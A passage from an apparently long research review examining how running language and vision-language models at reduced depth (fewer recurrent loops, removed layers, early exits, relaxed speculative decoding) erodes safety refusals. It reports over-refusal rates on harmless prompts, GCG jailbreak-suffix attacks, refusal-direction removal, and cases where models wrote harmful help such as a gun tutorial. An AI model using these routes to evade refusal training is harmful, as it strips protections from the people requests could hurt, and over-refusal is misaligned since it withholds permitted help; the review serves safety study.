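| Refusal gap | 78% | 16% | 96% | 56% |
| OlympiadBench | 83% | 3% | 90% | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 54% | 1% | 81% | 4% |

Refusal falls faster than GSM8K accuracy in every column but more slowly than AIME accuracy. At one loop, both models keep more of their refusal gap than of their ability on either hard test. In the base model Ouro-1.4B, multiple-choice knowledge fell about as much as refusal. Its MMLU score dropped from 67% at four loops to 41% at one. After correction for guessing, the model kept 38% of its MMLU score and 36% of its refusal gap. Azizi and colleagues correctly claim that refusal disappears sooner than any other ability they measured, but GSM8K was their only ability test that scored answers.

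### How well the measurements agree

At two or more loops, the three methods that use written answers gave refusal gaps within 4 points of each other, so neither answer length nor unfinished reasoning explains the loss. At one loop, the gaps differed by up to 16 points, though all three methods still showed a large fall. Sampling tokens randomly instead of always choosing the most likely one did not change how the depths ranked. Jailbreak prompts add to the effect of running fewer loops.

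The method without written answers gave less consistent support. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 41% of harmful prompts at full depth and 77% at one loop. The share barely changed on harmless prompts, so the shift toward complying was specific to harmful requests. In Ouro-1.4B, the relative probabilities also shifted toward complying, but the share of harmful prompts on which the complying sentence was more probable did not rise (90% at full depth, 87% at one loop). Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect.

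Another group's results also vary more from loop to loop. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested the released Ouro models on plain harmful prompts from four collections, without a filter for broken text:

| Harmful compliance | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 26% | 39% | 27% | 24% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 41% | 22% | 30% | 28% |

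The rise at two loops in the smaller model and at one loop in the larger one agrees with the other experiments. But the smaller model looks almost as safe at one loop as at four, and the larger one looks safest at two, so safety evidently doesn't improve with every added loop. Broken text could explain the smaller model's result, because the judge counts a useless answer as safe. It is less likely to explain the larger model's, since 98% of Ouro-2.6B's answers at two loops were coherent in the equal-length test. The prompts and the judge also differed from those in the other experiments, and both models complied with roughly a quarter of harmful requests even at full depth.

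Huginn offers weaker evidence about whether refusal falls faster than ability, because Azizi and colleagues give no maths scores for it. Maths would not have been a very sensitive measure of its ability anyway, since the model scores at most 38% on GSM8K even when it writes out its reasoning, according to *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). The released model gave harmful help on 46% of the harmful prompts at full depth, counting only coherent answers, so Azizi and colleagues trained it to refuse, which reduced the rate to 3%. The rate was 4% at eight loops, a quarter of full depth, and 19% at four.

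### Removing layers from ordinary models

For comparison, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size. They first removed a quarter, half or three quarters of its 28 layers. Removing even a quarter reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 73% to 1%. With three quarters removed, the judge labelled 95% of the answers to harmful prompts and 99% of those to harmless prompts as refusals, but many of these answers were presumably nonsense.

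They then tried removing fewer layers (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10) and added a second ordinary model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which also has 28 layers. They do not specify which layers they removed. Their measurements of Qwen3's internal state at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth would be consistent with removing layers from the end of the network, but this is only an inference. This omission is a serious gap in the design because the choice of layers can greatly change the damage.

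| Model | Layers removed | Answers kept | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 100% | 80% | 5% | 75 points | 8.9% | 73% |
| | 1 | 98% | 78% | 5% | 73 points | 9.8% | 63% |
| | 2 | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67 points | 14.3% | 46% |
| | 4 | 14% | 57% | 13% | 44 points | 27.0% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 100% | 99% | 45% | 54 points | 0.4% | 67% |
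| | 1 | 72% | 98% | 54% | 44 points | 0.5% | 34% |
| | 2 | 44% | 97% | 57% | 39 points | 0.9% | 14% |
| | 4 | 35% | 98% | 63% | 35 points | 1.1% | 3% |

Without two of its layers, Qwen3 kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its maths accuracy, a difference of 27 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 47). In Qwen2.5, the difference was 30 points without one layer and 52 without two, and both intervals exclude zero. Refusal outlasted maths in both Qwen models, as it did in the four small models pruned by Dhoka and colleagues. The Ouro models showed the opposite order.

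However, the comparison treats broken answers inconsistently. The maths score covers all 120 problems and counts broken answers as failures, while the refusal gap excludes them. This makes little difference when the filter keeps nearly everything, but the filter discarded 65% of Qwen3's answers to harmful prompts when two layers were removed. Only about 61 of the 260 harmful prompts received a readable refusal. If the discarded answers contained no refusals, the refusal gap over all prompts would be about 23 points, or 31% of the original gap. Qwen3 would then have lost a larger share of its refusal gap than of its maths score, as the Ouro models did.

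The filter may also remove refusals less often than other answers, because a short apology has less room for repetition than a long answer from a damaged model. The remaining answers could then make the model look more inclined to refuse than it is.

Qwen2.5 gives somewhat firmer evidence. Assuming that the filter removed the same share of answers to harmful and harmless prompts, and again counting broken answers as non-refusals, the model without one layer kept about 59% of its refusal gap and 51% of its maths performance. It still kept more of its refusal gap than of its maths performance, but the difference shrinks from 30 points to 7. The cleanest comparison is Qwen3 without one layer, where 98% of the answers passed the filter. That model kept 97% of its refusal gap and 86% of its maths performance, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

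With four layers removed, Qwen3 gave harmful help in 27% of the answers that weren't broken, but there were only 37 of these, and 10 were harmful. Over all 260 prompts, including those with broken answers, the judge found harmful help in 10%, compared with 9% for the intact model. Qwen2.5 hardly ever gave harmful help at any depth. After the heaviest cuts, the ordinary models could not solve maths problems or give usable help with much else. The Ouro models, in contrast, could still write coherent answers, including harmful ones, with half their loops removed.

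### Why the two kinds of model might differ

Pre-training probably explains part of the difference. The Ouro models were trained to predict text after every loop, so stopping early still gives the output head a state it was trained to decode. Removing a layer from an ordinary model gives the next layer an input that never occurred in training. An Ouro model with fewer loops therefore stays fluent enough to give harmful answers, while an ordinary model with fewer layers soon produces rambling text.

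Ouro-1.4B also uses all 24 of its layers even at one loop, so any safety layers among them still run. Its loss of refusal must therefore come from the missing repetitions rather than from deleted weights. Later loops do change this model's decisions. When Zhu and colleagues asked it whether pairs of often ambiguous questions meant the same thing, its answers after two loops matched its answers after four in only 36% of cases.

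Azizi and colleagues suggest that safety training takes place at one depth and does not transfer to shallower settings. This describes their own training of Huginn, but it is less certain for the released Ouro models, because Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the Thinking versions on maths, code, science and conversation, with no separate category for safety data. The models may have learned to refuse from examples scattered through their instruction data. If so, they had little training in refusing and would easily lose the behaviour, whatever their architecture.

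Both ordinary models come from the Qwen family and were trained differently from Ouro. Qwen2.5 also refused 45% of the harmless prompts before any layers were cut, so it started out far more cautious. To attribute the difference to recurrence, researchers would need to train a recurrent and an ordinary model on the same data and then reduce the depth of both.

### Recognising harm without refusing

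A model might stop refusing because it no longer recognises harmful requests. To test this, Azizi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the model's internal state after each loop. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

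| Model | Probe AUC, one loop | Probe AUC, four loops | Similarity of one-loop and final refusal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.41 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.49 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.84 |

The probe worked almost as well after one loop as after four, so Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still held nearly all the information needed to separate the prompts after one loop, even though its refusal gap had fallen by more than 80%. As with other probes, high scores may partly reflect alarming words in the prompts, and they don't show that the model uses the information.

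The last column gives the cosine similarity between the refusal direction after one loop and the one at full depth. In the two smaller models, the directions were far apart after one loop, much closer after two, and nearly identical after three. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the early state already contains the information about harm, but not yet in the form that the rest of the model turns into a refusal.

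They also point out that the larger model's direction settles earliest and that this model keeps the most refusal. This suggests a link, but they have only three models, and the other two don't follow the pattern. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's direction was slightly more settled than Ouro-1.4B's, yet the Thinking model kept less than half as much of its refusal gap.

Interventions on the refusal direction gave mixed results too. Removing the direction at full depth reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Adding the full-depth direction at one loop raised the refusal gap of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from −17 to +22 points. In the other two models, it increased refusals of both kinds of prompt but did not widen the gap much. No model responded strongly to both tests, so an unsettled refusal direction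 is probably only part of the explanation.

Zhu and colleagues had interpreted the same loss differently, suggesting that Ouro-1.4B gives unsafe answers because it has difficulty telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. They plotted the model's internal states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions. The two groups moved further apart with more loops, and the prompts that received unsafe answers mostly lay near the boundary. Such a plot shows only the two directions in which the states vary most, whereas a probe can detect a difference along any direction. Harm could therefore be readable after one loop and become more prominent later, which would make both observations correct.

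### Spending the loops more cleverly

Across all models and settings, the average number of loops Ouro's exit gate allowed for harmful and harmless prompts differed by less than 0.06. The gate's final training rewards it for continuing when another loop would noticeably improve the next-token prediction, with no separate signal for harm. If the gate automatically gave harmful requests more loops, a model could save computation on other requests without losing refusal.

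Azizi and colleagues count the exit gate as a failed repair, but their appendix shows that it preserved almost all of Ouro-1.4B's refusal gap. With the gate set to exit early, the model used 46% of its full computation and had a gap of 70 points, compared with 71 at full depth. A fixed number of loops with the same average computation would have given about 47 points. All these figures come from unfiltered answers. The gate can set a different depth for each token, so it may allow extra loops for the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. The gate gave little or no benefit in the two Thinking models.

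The other approach is to choose a depth for each request. In a simulation on Ouro-1.4B, an ideal selector, given each prompt's outcome at every depth, reached a refusal gap of 90 points, well above the model's normal full-depth result, with an average of 1.5 loops. But this selector has up to four attempts at every prompt and keeps whichever one succeeds, so part of its advantage is luck.

A more realistic selector chose the depth based only on whether each prompt was harmful, using one depth for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones. It did about as well as a fixed depth for every prompt, so even a perfect detector of harmful prompts would be little help in choosing the depth. In Ouro-1.4B, for example, running harmful prompts through four loops keeps their refusal rate at 89%, but running harmless prompts through only one loop means refusing 40% of them. The gap between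 the two rates would be 49 points, far below the 74 points when every prompt gets four loops.

### Safety training at random depths

Since neither run-time method recovered the loss reliably, Azizi and colleagues changed the training. They used LoRA, with 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 general instructions and 600 maths problems as training data. The standard approach measures the error only after the last loop. Their alternative picks a loop at random for each example and measures the error there:

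$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\{1,\dots,4\}}\left[-\log p^{(t)}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the desired answer and $p^{(t)}$ the probability the model gives it after loop $t$. A third version weights the loops according to the exit gate. Every column of the table except the last shows Ouro-1.4B at one loop.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | GSM8K, one loop | GSM8K, four loops |
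|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 40% | 26 points | 27.0% | 43% | 78% |
| Last loop only | 98% | 87% | 12 points | 0.9% | 32% | 80% |
| Weighted by exit gate | 99% | 93% | 7 points | 0.9% | 32% | 84% |
| Random loop | 98% | 59% | 40 points | 0.8% | 30% | 78% |

All three kinds of training almost eliminated help with harmful requests at one loop, so they would score about equally well on a test of harmful compliance alone. The resulting models differed on harmless prompts. When asked to describe typical treatments for schizophrenia, the model trained on random loops answered, while the model trained on the last loop apologised and said it couldn't give a comprehensive list.

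The advantage persisted when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. The refusal gap at one loop averaged 43 points with random-loop training and 7 points with last-loop training, and the ranges did not overlap. Random-loop training may slightly reduce ability. Its full-depth maths accuracy averaged 75% over the three runs, compared with 79% for last-loop training, but with 120 problems per run, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

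A model that refuses 59% of harmless prompts is still of little use, even if many of those prompts sound dangerous. With two loops, a more realistic setting, random-loop training gave a refusal gap of 70 points, compared with 54 for last-loop training and 57 for the released model. It also nearly eliminated help with harmful prompts, though refusals of harmless prompts rose from 15% in the released model to 28%.

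On Huginn, random-depth training kept harmful compliance at or below 4% at every depth tested from 1 to 32 loops. Azizi and colleagues present this as a success on a second family of models, but the refusal gap, the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, was less favourable. At four loops it was 38 points with random-depth training and 45 with standard training, and standard training also had the larger gap at 8, 16 and 32 loops. With one loop, the model trained at random depths refused harmful and harmless prompts equally often. On Huginn, random-depth training therefore lowered harmful compliance at shallow depths but made the model somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

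Wang and colleagues had less success with a related idea. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and averaged its loss over all four loops. The resulting 1.4B model gave harmful help on an average of 20% of plain harmful prompts across the four depths, compared with 18% after ordinary DPO. For the 2.6B model, the same averages were 39% and 37%.

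This does not necessarily contradict the results of random-loop training. Azizi and colleagues paired every harmful prompt with a refusal, whereas in 44% of the preference pairs used for DPO both answers were unsafe. Training on such pairs at every depth may only teach the model to prefer one unsafe answer to another. The measures also differ, since random-loop training improved on last-loop training mainly by reducing refusals of harmless prompts, which Wang and colleagues do not report for their all-loop version of DPO.

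The paper's method, SafeBridge, adds a label for whether each answer is safe and gives loops two to four a few adjustable parameters of their own, about 0.02% of the model's total. In the 1.4B model, this reduced harmful compliance on plain prompts to at most 0.3% at two, three and four loops. Harmful compliance was still 15% at one loop, which the training did not target directly. At full depth, the model refused 6% of XSTest's safe prompts, fewer than the released model, but at two loops it refused 52%.

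## Early exits tested with adversarial prompts

An ordinary model can also run at reduced depth through early exits, which take its output from an intermediate layer. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) found that these exits were harder to jailbreak than the full model (*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*). This may be largely because the exits were weak models. Recurrent-depth models seemed to show the opposite, giving more help with harmful requests when they ran fewer loops, but the two experiments measured different things.

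### Exits added to a frozen model

An ordinary model's output head has only learned to read the last layer, so Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Balcony*, add one new transformer layer at each exit. The new layer starts as a copy of the model's last layer and then learns to imitate the full model's output. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_k\right)$$

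where $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_k$ are the next-token probabilities at full depth and at exit $k$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ and is zero when they are identical. The original weights stay frozen, so the full model behaves exactly as it did before. With LLaMA3-8B, the smallest version ran 1.9 times as fast as the full model.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of two 32-layer models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They attacked each exit with GCG, which appends an optimised suffix to a harmful request, and used an automated judge to decide whether the attack had worked. They measured each attack success rate on 50 prompts.

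| Model | Output read from | HarmBench | AdvBench | MMLU, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 31.0% |
| | Layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 61.4% |
| | Layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 62.6% |
| | Full depth | 28% | 28% | 62.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Layer 15 | 36% | 46% | 36.9% |
| | Full depth | 44% | 54% | 40.9% |

Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that shallow exits are consistently more robust, though by very different amounts in the two models. For LLaMA3, the attack succeeded on 3 of 100 prompts at layer 15 and on 28 of 100 at full depth, a difference too large to be chance. The corresponding totals for LLaMA2 are 41 and 49. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +22 points, so the LLaMA2 results are compatible with no effect.

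### Resistant or merely weak?

At layer 15, LLaMA3 scored 31% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. After correction for guessing, it kept only 16% of its full-depth score. A model this weak may fail to give harmful help because it can't help much with anything.

The exit at layer 18 is harder to explain. It kept 98% of the corrected MMLU score, yet the attack succeeded on only 6 of 100 prompts. This is the study's best evidence that something other than inability protects the shallower exits. However, MMLU only requires the model to pick an answer, and the same exit kept about 61% of its corrected score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test.

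Harmful help usually requires a longer written answer, and multiple-choice scores can be as poor a guide to whether a model can write one at an early exit as they are after pruning. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) read the output of an unmodified Llama-2-7B from its middle layer. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 46% to 39%, but accuracy on NaturalQuestions, which has open-ended answers, fell from 25% to less than 0.1%. Even after training meant to make early exits usable, NaturalQuestions accuracy reached only 4%. Balcony's added layers may do better, but Najmuldeen and Mousavi report no test of open-ended writing and no check for broken text.

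The difference between the two models also fits an explanation based on ability. The full LLaMA3 model beat the full LLaMA2 model on all six multiple-choice tests, but at layer 15 LLaMA3 did worse than LLaMA2 on five of them. LLaMA2's layer 15 exit was therefore generally more capable, and it was also easier to jailbreak.

LLaMA3's exits were also much weaker than they could have been. Jamialahmadi and colleagues published scores for their own exits on the same two models. They list their smallest versions by parameter count rather than by layer, but the counts fit an exit at layer 15. The table compares the scores on PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and ARC-Easy (school science).

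| Model | Output read from | PIQA, *Balcony* | PIQA, jailbreak study | ARC-Easy, *Balcony* | ARC-Easy, jailbreak study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Full depth | 78.1% | 78.7% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| | Smallest version | 73.5% | 74.2% | 64.9% | 61.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Full depth | 80.1% | 80.6% | 81.8% | 77.7% |
| | Smallest version | 75.0% | 63.4% | 70.0% | 47.6% |

The LLaMA2 scores and the full-depth LLaMA3 scores agree well, apart from small gaps that may come from different scoring rules. But the LLaMA3 exit in the jailbreak study scored 12 points lower on PIQA and 22 points lower on ARC-Easy than the one the method's inventors built. The same training set-up apparently produced exits of very different quality in the two models, which weakens Najmuldeen and Mousavi's argument that using it for both rules out training as the cause of the difference in robustness.

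LLaMA3 may be part of the problem. Elhoushi and colleagues found it far harder to get usable predictions from its middle layers than from LLaMA2's. When they took the output from the middle layer without extra training, LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 27.6%, close to chance. They suspect that LLaMA3's much longer pre-training is the cause.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi suggest that LLaMA3's shallow exits seem robust because little ability has formed at that depth, but they also argue that the low attack success rate can't be dismissed as a sign that the model is broken. To support the second claim, they report that adding the attack suffixes to multiple-choice questions barely changed most scores. At layer 15, for example, LLaMA3's MMLU score went from 31.0% to 30.6%. This shows that the suffixes did little further damage, but the exit was already weak without them.

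### Models with little trained refusal

The study describes the frozen models as safety-aligned in its introduction but as pretrained in its description of the method. The experiment almost certainly used models without chat training, because their scores closely match those of the pretrained versions. At full depth, the two models scored 69.1% and 73.4% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Jamialahmadi and colleagues report 69.1% and 73.6% for the pretrained versions.

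Pretrained models without safety training sometimes refuse harmful requests. *SafeEvo* (2026) found refusal rates between 15% and 48% on such requests for three pretrained models, including Llama-3-8B. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard pretrained model completed 44% of unsafe prompts without any optimised attack. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has had safety training, began its reply with a stock refusal on 96.1% of harmful prompts.

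When an attack on a chat model fails, the model has usually refused, but a pretrained model may instead have continued the request with more questions or drifted off the subject. The full pretrained LLaMA3 model's 28% attack success rate therefore doesn't imply that it refused the other 72% of requests, and the results can't show whether trained refusal survives at an early exit.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi also did not test the harmful prompts without a suffix, so their results don't show how many of the successes the suffix caused. They did not measure refusals of harmless prompts either.

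They made the suffixes separately for each exit. This is a sensible way to imitate an attacker who knows which exit a system uses, but each exit therefore faced a different set of prompts. It also undermines their interpretation that suffixes crafted against LLaMA2 "transfer effectively" to its early exits. Testing transfer would require making a suffix for the full model and then trying it on the exits.

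### Resisting an attack and refusing a plain request

An optimised attack succeeds only if the suffix can steer the model and the model can then write a useful answer. Reducing depth can damage these abilities along with refusal, so refusals of plain requests may become rarer while the attack also becomes less effective. An invented example shows the pattern:

| Invented model | Plain harmful requests answered | Same requests answered with an optimised suffix |
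|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 2% | 28% |
| Shallow exit | 10% | 12% |

The shallow exit helps with five times as many plain harmful requests, which anyone can make without special tools, although the attack succeeds less than half as often against it.

Early exits could still provide some real resistance to attack. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that they often beat the full model when the prompt contained misleading material, apparently because this material overrides a correct early prediction in the later layers. If an attack suffix also needs the later layers to take effect, a shallow exit would weaken it even in a capable model.

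But low ability alone doesn't protect a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested small and large chat models on 200 jailbreak prompts from four public collections. The attacks succeeded 80.5% of the time on Qwen3-0.6B and 10.5% on Qwen3-8B. On Llama models, they succeeded 89.5% of the time with 1 billion parameters and 8.5% with 8 billion. The small models are complete and trained to chat, so they can presumably write fluent answers that a damaged exit can't.

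To determine how early exits affect safety, researchers would need to add them to a chat model and test every exit with harmless prompts and with harmful prompts, both with and without adversarial attacks. They would also need to test any automatic rule for choosing the exit, since the learned rule in the Ouro models chose exits regardless of whether a request was harmful.

### When the full model checks every token

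All these risks concern exits whose output goes straight to the user. Early exits can also draft text for the full model to check, a method called self-speculative decoding. In the version by Elhoushi and colleagues, the first layers draft several tokens one at a time, and the remaining layers then check them all in a single pass. The model keeps the drafted tokens until one differs from the full model's choice, uses the full model's choice there, and starts a new draft. This made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, because checking several tokens together takes less time than producing them one by one with the full model. Jamialahmadi and colleagues suggest using Balcony's exits in the same way.

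Whether this preserves the full model's behaviour depends on the rule for accepting a drafted token. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) sets out the two exact rules. If the model always picks its most likely token, known as greedy decoding, the check accepts a draft only when it matches the full model's top choice. Elhoushi and colleagues used greedy decoding in their experiments. If the model samples tokens at random, the check accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability

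$$\min\left(1, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the exit's probability for the token and $q$ is the full model's. After a rejection, the model draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, q(x) - p(x))$. Accepted drafts then produce $x$ with probability $\min(p(x), q(x))$, and replacements supply exactly the missing amount:

$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0, q(x) - p(x)) = q(x)$$

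Suppose a shallow exit would start its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time, while the full model would choose "Sure" only 2% of the time. The check accepts a drafted "Sure" with probability 0.02/0.70, or about 3%, so the reply starts with "Sure" 2% of the time, the same as without the exit. Under this rule, an exit that drafts unsafe replies slows the system down but does not make it less safe.

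Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested this with separate draft models and greedy decoding. One draft model had been trained to prefer harmful answers, but in all 4,006 samples the system's output was identical to its output with an ordinary draft model. In a comparison with the full model running alone, 267 of 2,859 outputs differed somewhere in their wording, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding in the computation. Only 10 of these differences changed the safety score. *SpecPilot* (2026) points out that rounding matters only when two candidate tokens are almost tied.

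Some systems relax the rule to gain speed. One version, given in *VIA-SD* (2026), accepts a draft with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{q(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p(x)}\right)$$

The usual rule corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the system in the example would accept "Sure" twice as often, and 4% of replies would start with it.

Zhang and colleagues compared six relaxed rules, using the small models as drafters for the large ones. Their published averages imply that jailbreak success rose from 10.5% to about 26% for Qwen and from 8.5% to about 34% for Llama. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 93% to about 90% for Qwen and from 82% to about 79% for Llama. Some of Llama's increase in jailbreak success is probably noise, since the rate was about 16% even under the exact rule, which should have kept it close to 8.5%.

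Applying the exact rule to only the first few tokens of each reply removed most of the harm from relaxed checking. For Qwen, applying it to the first token lowered jailbreak success by about 19 points. Llama needed it on the first four tokens, which lowered jailbreak success by about 26 points. Average speed hardly changed for either model. These experiments used separate draft models, so it remains untested whether relaxed checking does as much harm when an early exit produces the draft.

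Even the exact rule preserves only the behaviour the full model has after any training for early exits. Balcony leaves the full model's weights unchanged, but LayerSkip retrains them, which lowered LLaMA3-8B's full-depth MMLU score from 66.5% to 60.5%. If this kind of retraining weakened a chat model's refusals, self-speculative decoding would reproduce the weakened refusals.

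## Skipping layers in the image encoder of vision-language models

Vision-language models have a second stack of layers, the image encoder, which a developer can also cut short. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Layer-wise Alignment* while leaving the language model whole, and the models then often helped with harmful requests that they normally refused. The first version of the study, posted in November 2024, covered LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and the version published in 2025 added LLaVA-NeXT. All three are open models from 2023 and 2024.

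### How a picture reaches the language model

An image encoder, usually a transformer, turns the picture into a set of vectors, known as features. A small network called a projector converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then reads them together with the user's text and writes an answer. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model, Vicuna-7B, has 32. The whole process can be written as

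$$y = \pi\left(P(e_l),\, e_T\right)$$

where $e_l$ stands for the features after encoder layer $l$, $P$ for the projector, $e_T$ for the text, $\pi$ for the language model and $y$ for the answer. LLaVA-1.5 normally uses the second-to-last encoder layer. An early exit takes the features from a lower layer and skips the rest of the encoder. This needs no other change, because every encoder layer produces vectors of the same size.

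But features from earlier layers are unfamiliar to the rest of the model. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training procedure, in which the projector first learns from captioned pictures and the model then learns to follow instructions about pictures. Both stages normally use features from one fixed layer near the end of the encoder, so neither the projector nor the language model has ever received features from, say, layer 10.

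Bachu and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use intermediate features, or combine several layers, to improve performance as well as to save computing time. Developers who only want better performance could therefore run into the same problem.

### Harmful requests with harmless pictures

Bachu and colleagues paired harmful text with harmless pictures and used no jailbreak wording. Their "custom prompts" are ten AdvBench requests with endings such as "in this city?", randomly paired with pictures of, for example, a skyline or a television. The researchers also paired AdvBench requests with everyday photographs in a second set, and used RedTeam 2K, a larger collection of harmful requests with pictures.

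In one example, LLaVA-NeXT received a picture of cars and a request for a tutorial on making a gun. It refused with image features from the usual encoder layer, but began to give instructions with features from layer 10 or 11. LLaVA-1.5 normally refused to write a manual on sexually harassing women, but wrote one with features from layer 19 or layer 22, the latter at most two layers before the usual one.

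Other examples are less convincing. When Llama 3.2 was given features from layer 5 and asked to design a website for making drug pipes, it wrote that the picture showed a person holding a pipe and was not a website. The picture showed a television. Bachu and colleagues present this answer as harmful, but it doesn't help with the request.

### Where harm peaks depends on the judge

They scored the answers in four ways. The safety classifier Llama Guard and three human volunteers judged whether each answer was harmful. Perspective API, which detects abusive language, scored toxicity, and a reward model trained on human preferences gave higher scores to better answers. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results on the custom prompts, averaged over three groups of exits.

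| Measure | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, according to Llama Guard | 75% | 70% | 49% |
| Harmful, according to the volunteers | 30% | 55% | 66% |
| Toxicity score | 8.2 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Reward score (higher is better) | 0.57 | −0.34 | −0.52 |

Llama Guard's ratings show more harm at earlier exits, while ratings from the volunteers and the reward model show less. On the AdvBench requests with everyday photographs, however, the volunteers found the most harm in the middle group (83%, compared with 40% for the earliest exits and 64% for the latest).

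Incomplete or incoherent answers are a likely reason for the disagreement. Bachu and colleagues acknowledge that the earliest exits sometimes produced such answers, and that Llama Guard labelled a single Cyrillic letter unsafe. Toxicity scores can also be too high when a refusal repeats the wording of the request. One polite refusal that did so scored 42, while "I'm sorry" alone scored 1.7.

The human ratings are probably the best guide, and they suggest that harm peaks at middle or late exits, where the model can still write a coherent answer. The volunteers did not know which setting had produced each answer, and they agreed closely with each other. But each volunteer rated only 200 answers, which is too few to say exactly where the peak lies. If these were spread evenly over both prompt sets, the three groups of exits, and the models before and after safety training, each percentage is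 based on about 17 answers and has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

None of these groups shows how the model behaves without an early exit, because the last group combines the usual layer with seven others. The paper gives separate results for the usual layer only in charts. If the model never gave harmful help when using that layer, the other seven would have to average about 55% harmful responses, as judged by Llama Guard.

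The earliest exits also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. On 150 safe prompts from XSTest, each paired with a photograph, LLaVA-1.5 refused 8.4% when it used features from layers 1 to 8, compared with about 3% when it used features from later layers. It appears that over-refusal and harmful compliance can both be high at the same exits, if Llama Guard's harm classifications are accurate.

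### Unfamiliar features or lost content?

Bachu and colleagues attribute the harmful answers to a mismatch with training. Safety training covered harmful text combined with image features from the usual layer. Combining the same text with features from another layer puts the language model in an internal state that this training did not cover, where it can still write fluently but may not refuse.

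When the image encoder exits early, the harmful request still passes through every layer of the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder never receives the request, so the skipped layers could not have recognised it as harmful. The plain-language summary of *Layer-wise Alignment* is therefore misleading when it compares the early exit to stopping the model midway through its reasoning, before its safety mechanisms apply.

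The simplest alternative explanation, that refusal fails because the lower layers have extracted less of the picture's content, seems doubtful. A model does not need to recognise a skyline to identify a request for a bomb as harmful, and much of the content survives at later exits. At layer 22, LLaVA-1.5's harmful answer mentioned mountains and lightning, apparently from the picture. At layer 21, when asked whether a picture could show a hotel room, the model listed a bed and a desk, which the question had not mentioned. Lost content may matter more at the earliest exits, as Llama 3.2's mistake about the television suggests.

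Pictures can also weaken refusal without any early exit. Yang and colleagues note that even a blank picture can lead a model to answer a harmful request that it would refuse as text alone. They suggest the cause is the distance between image and text vectors inside the language model. Across five models, a larger distance correlated with more unsafe answers (r = 0.71), though with so few models this could easily be chance.

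Their training experiment is stronger evidence. While the projector was learning from captions, they added a penalty for the distance between the two kinds of vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\left\lVert f_a^{v} - f_b^{t}\right\rVert^2$$

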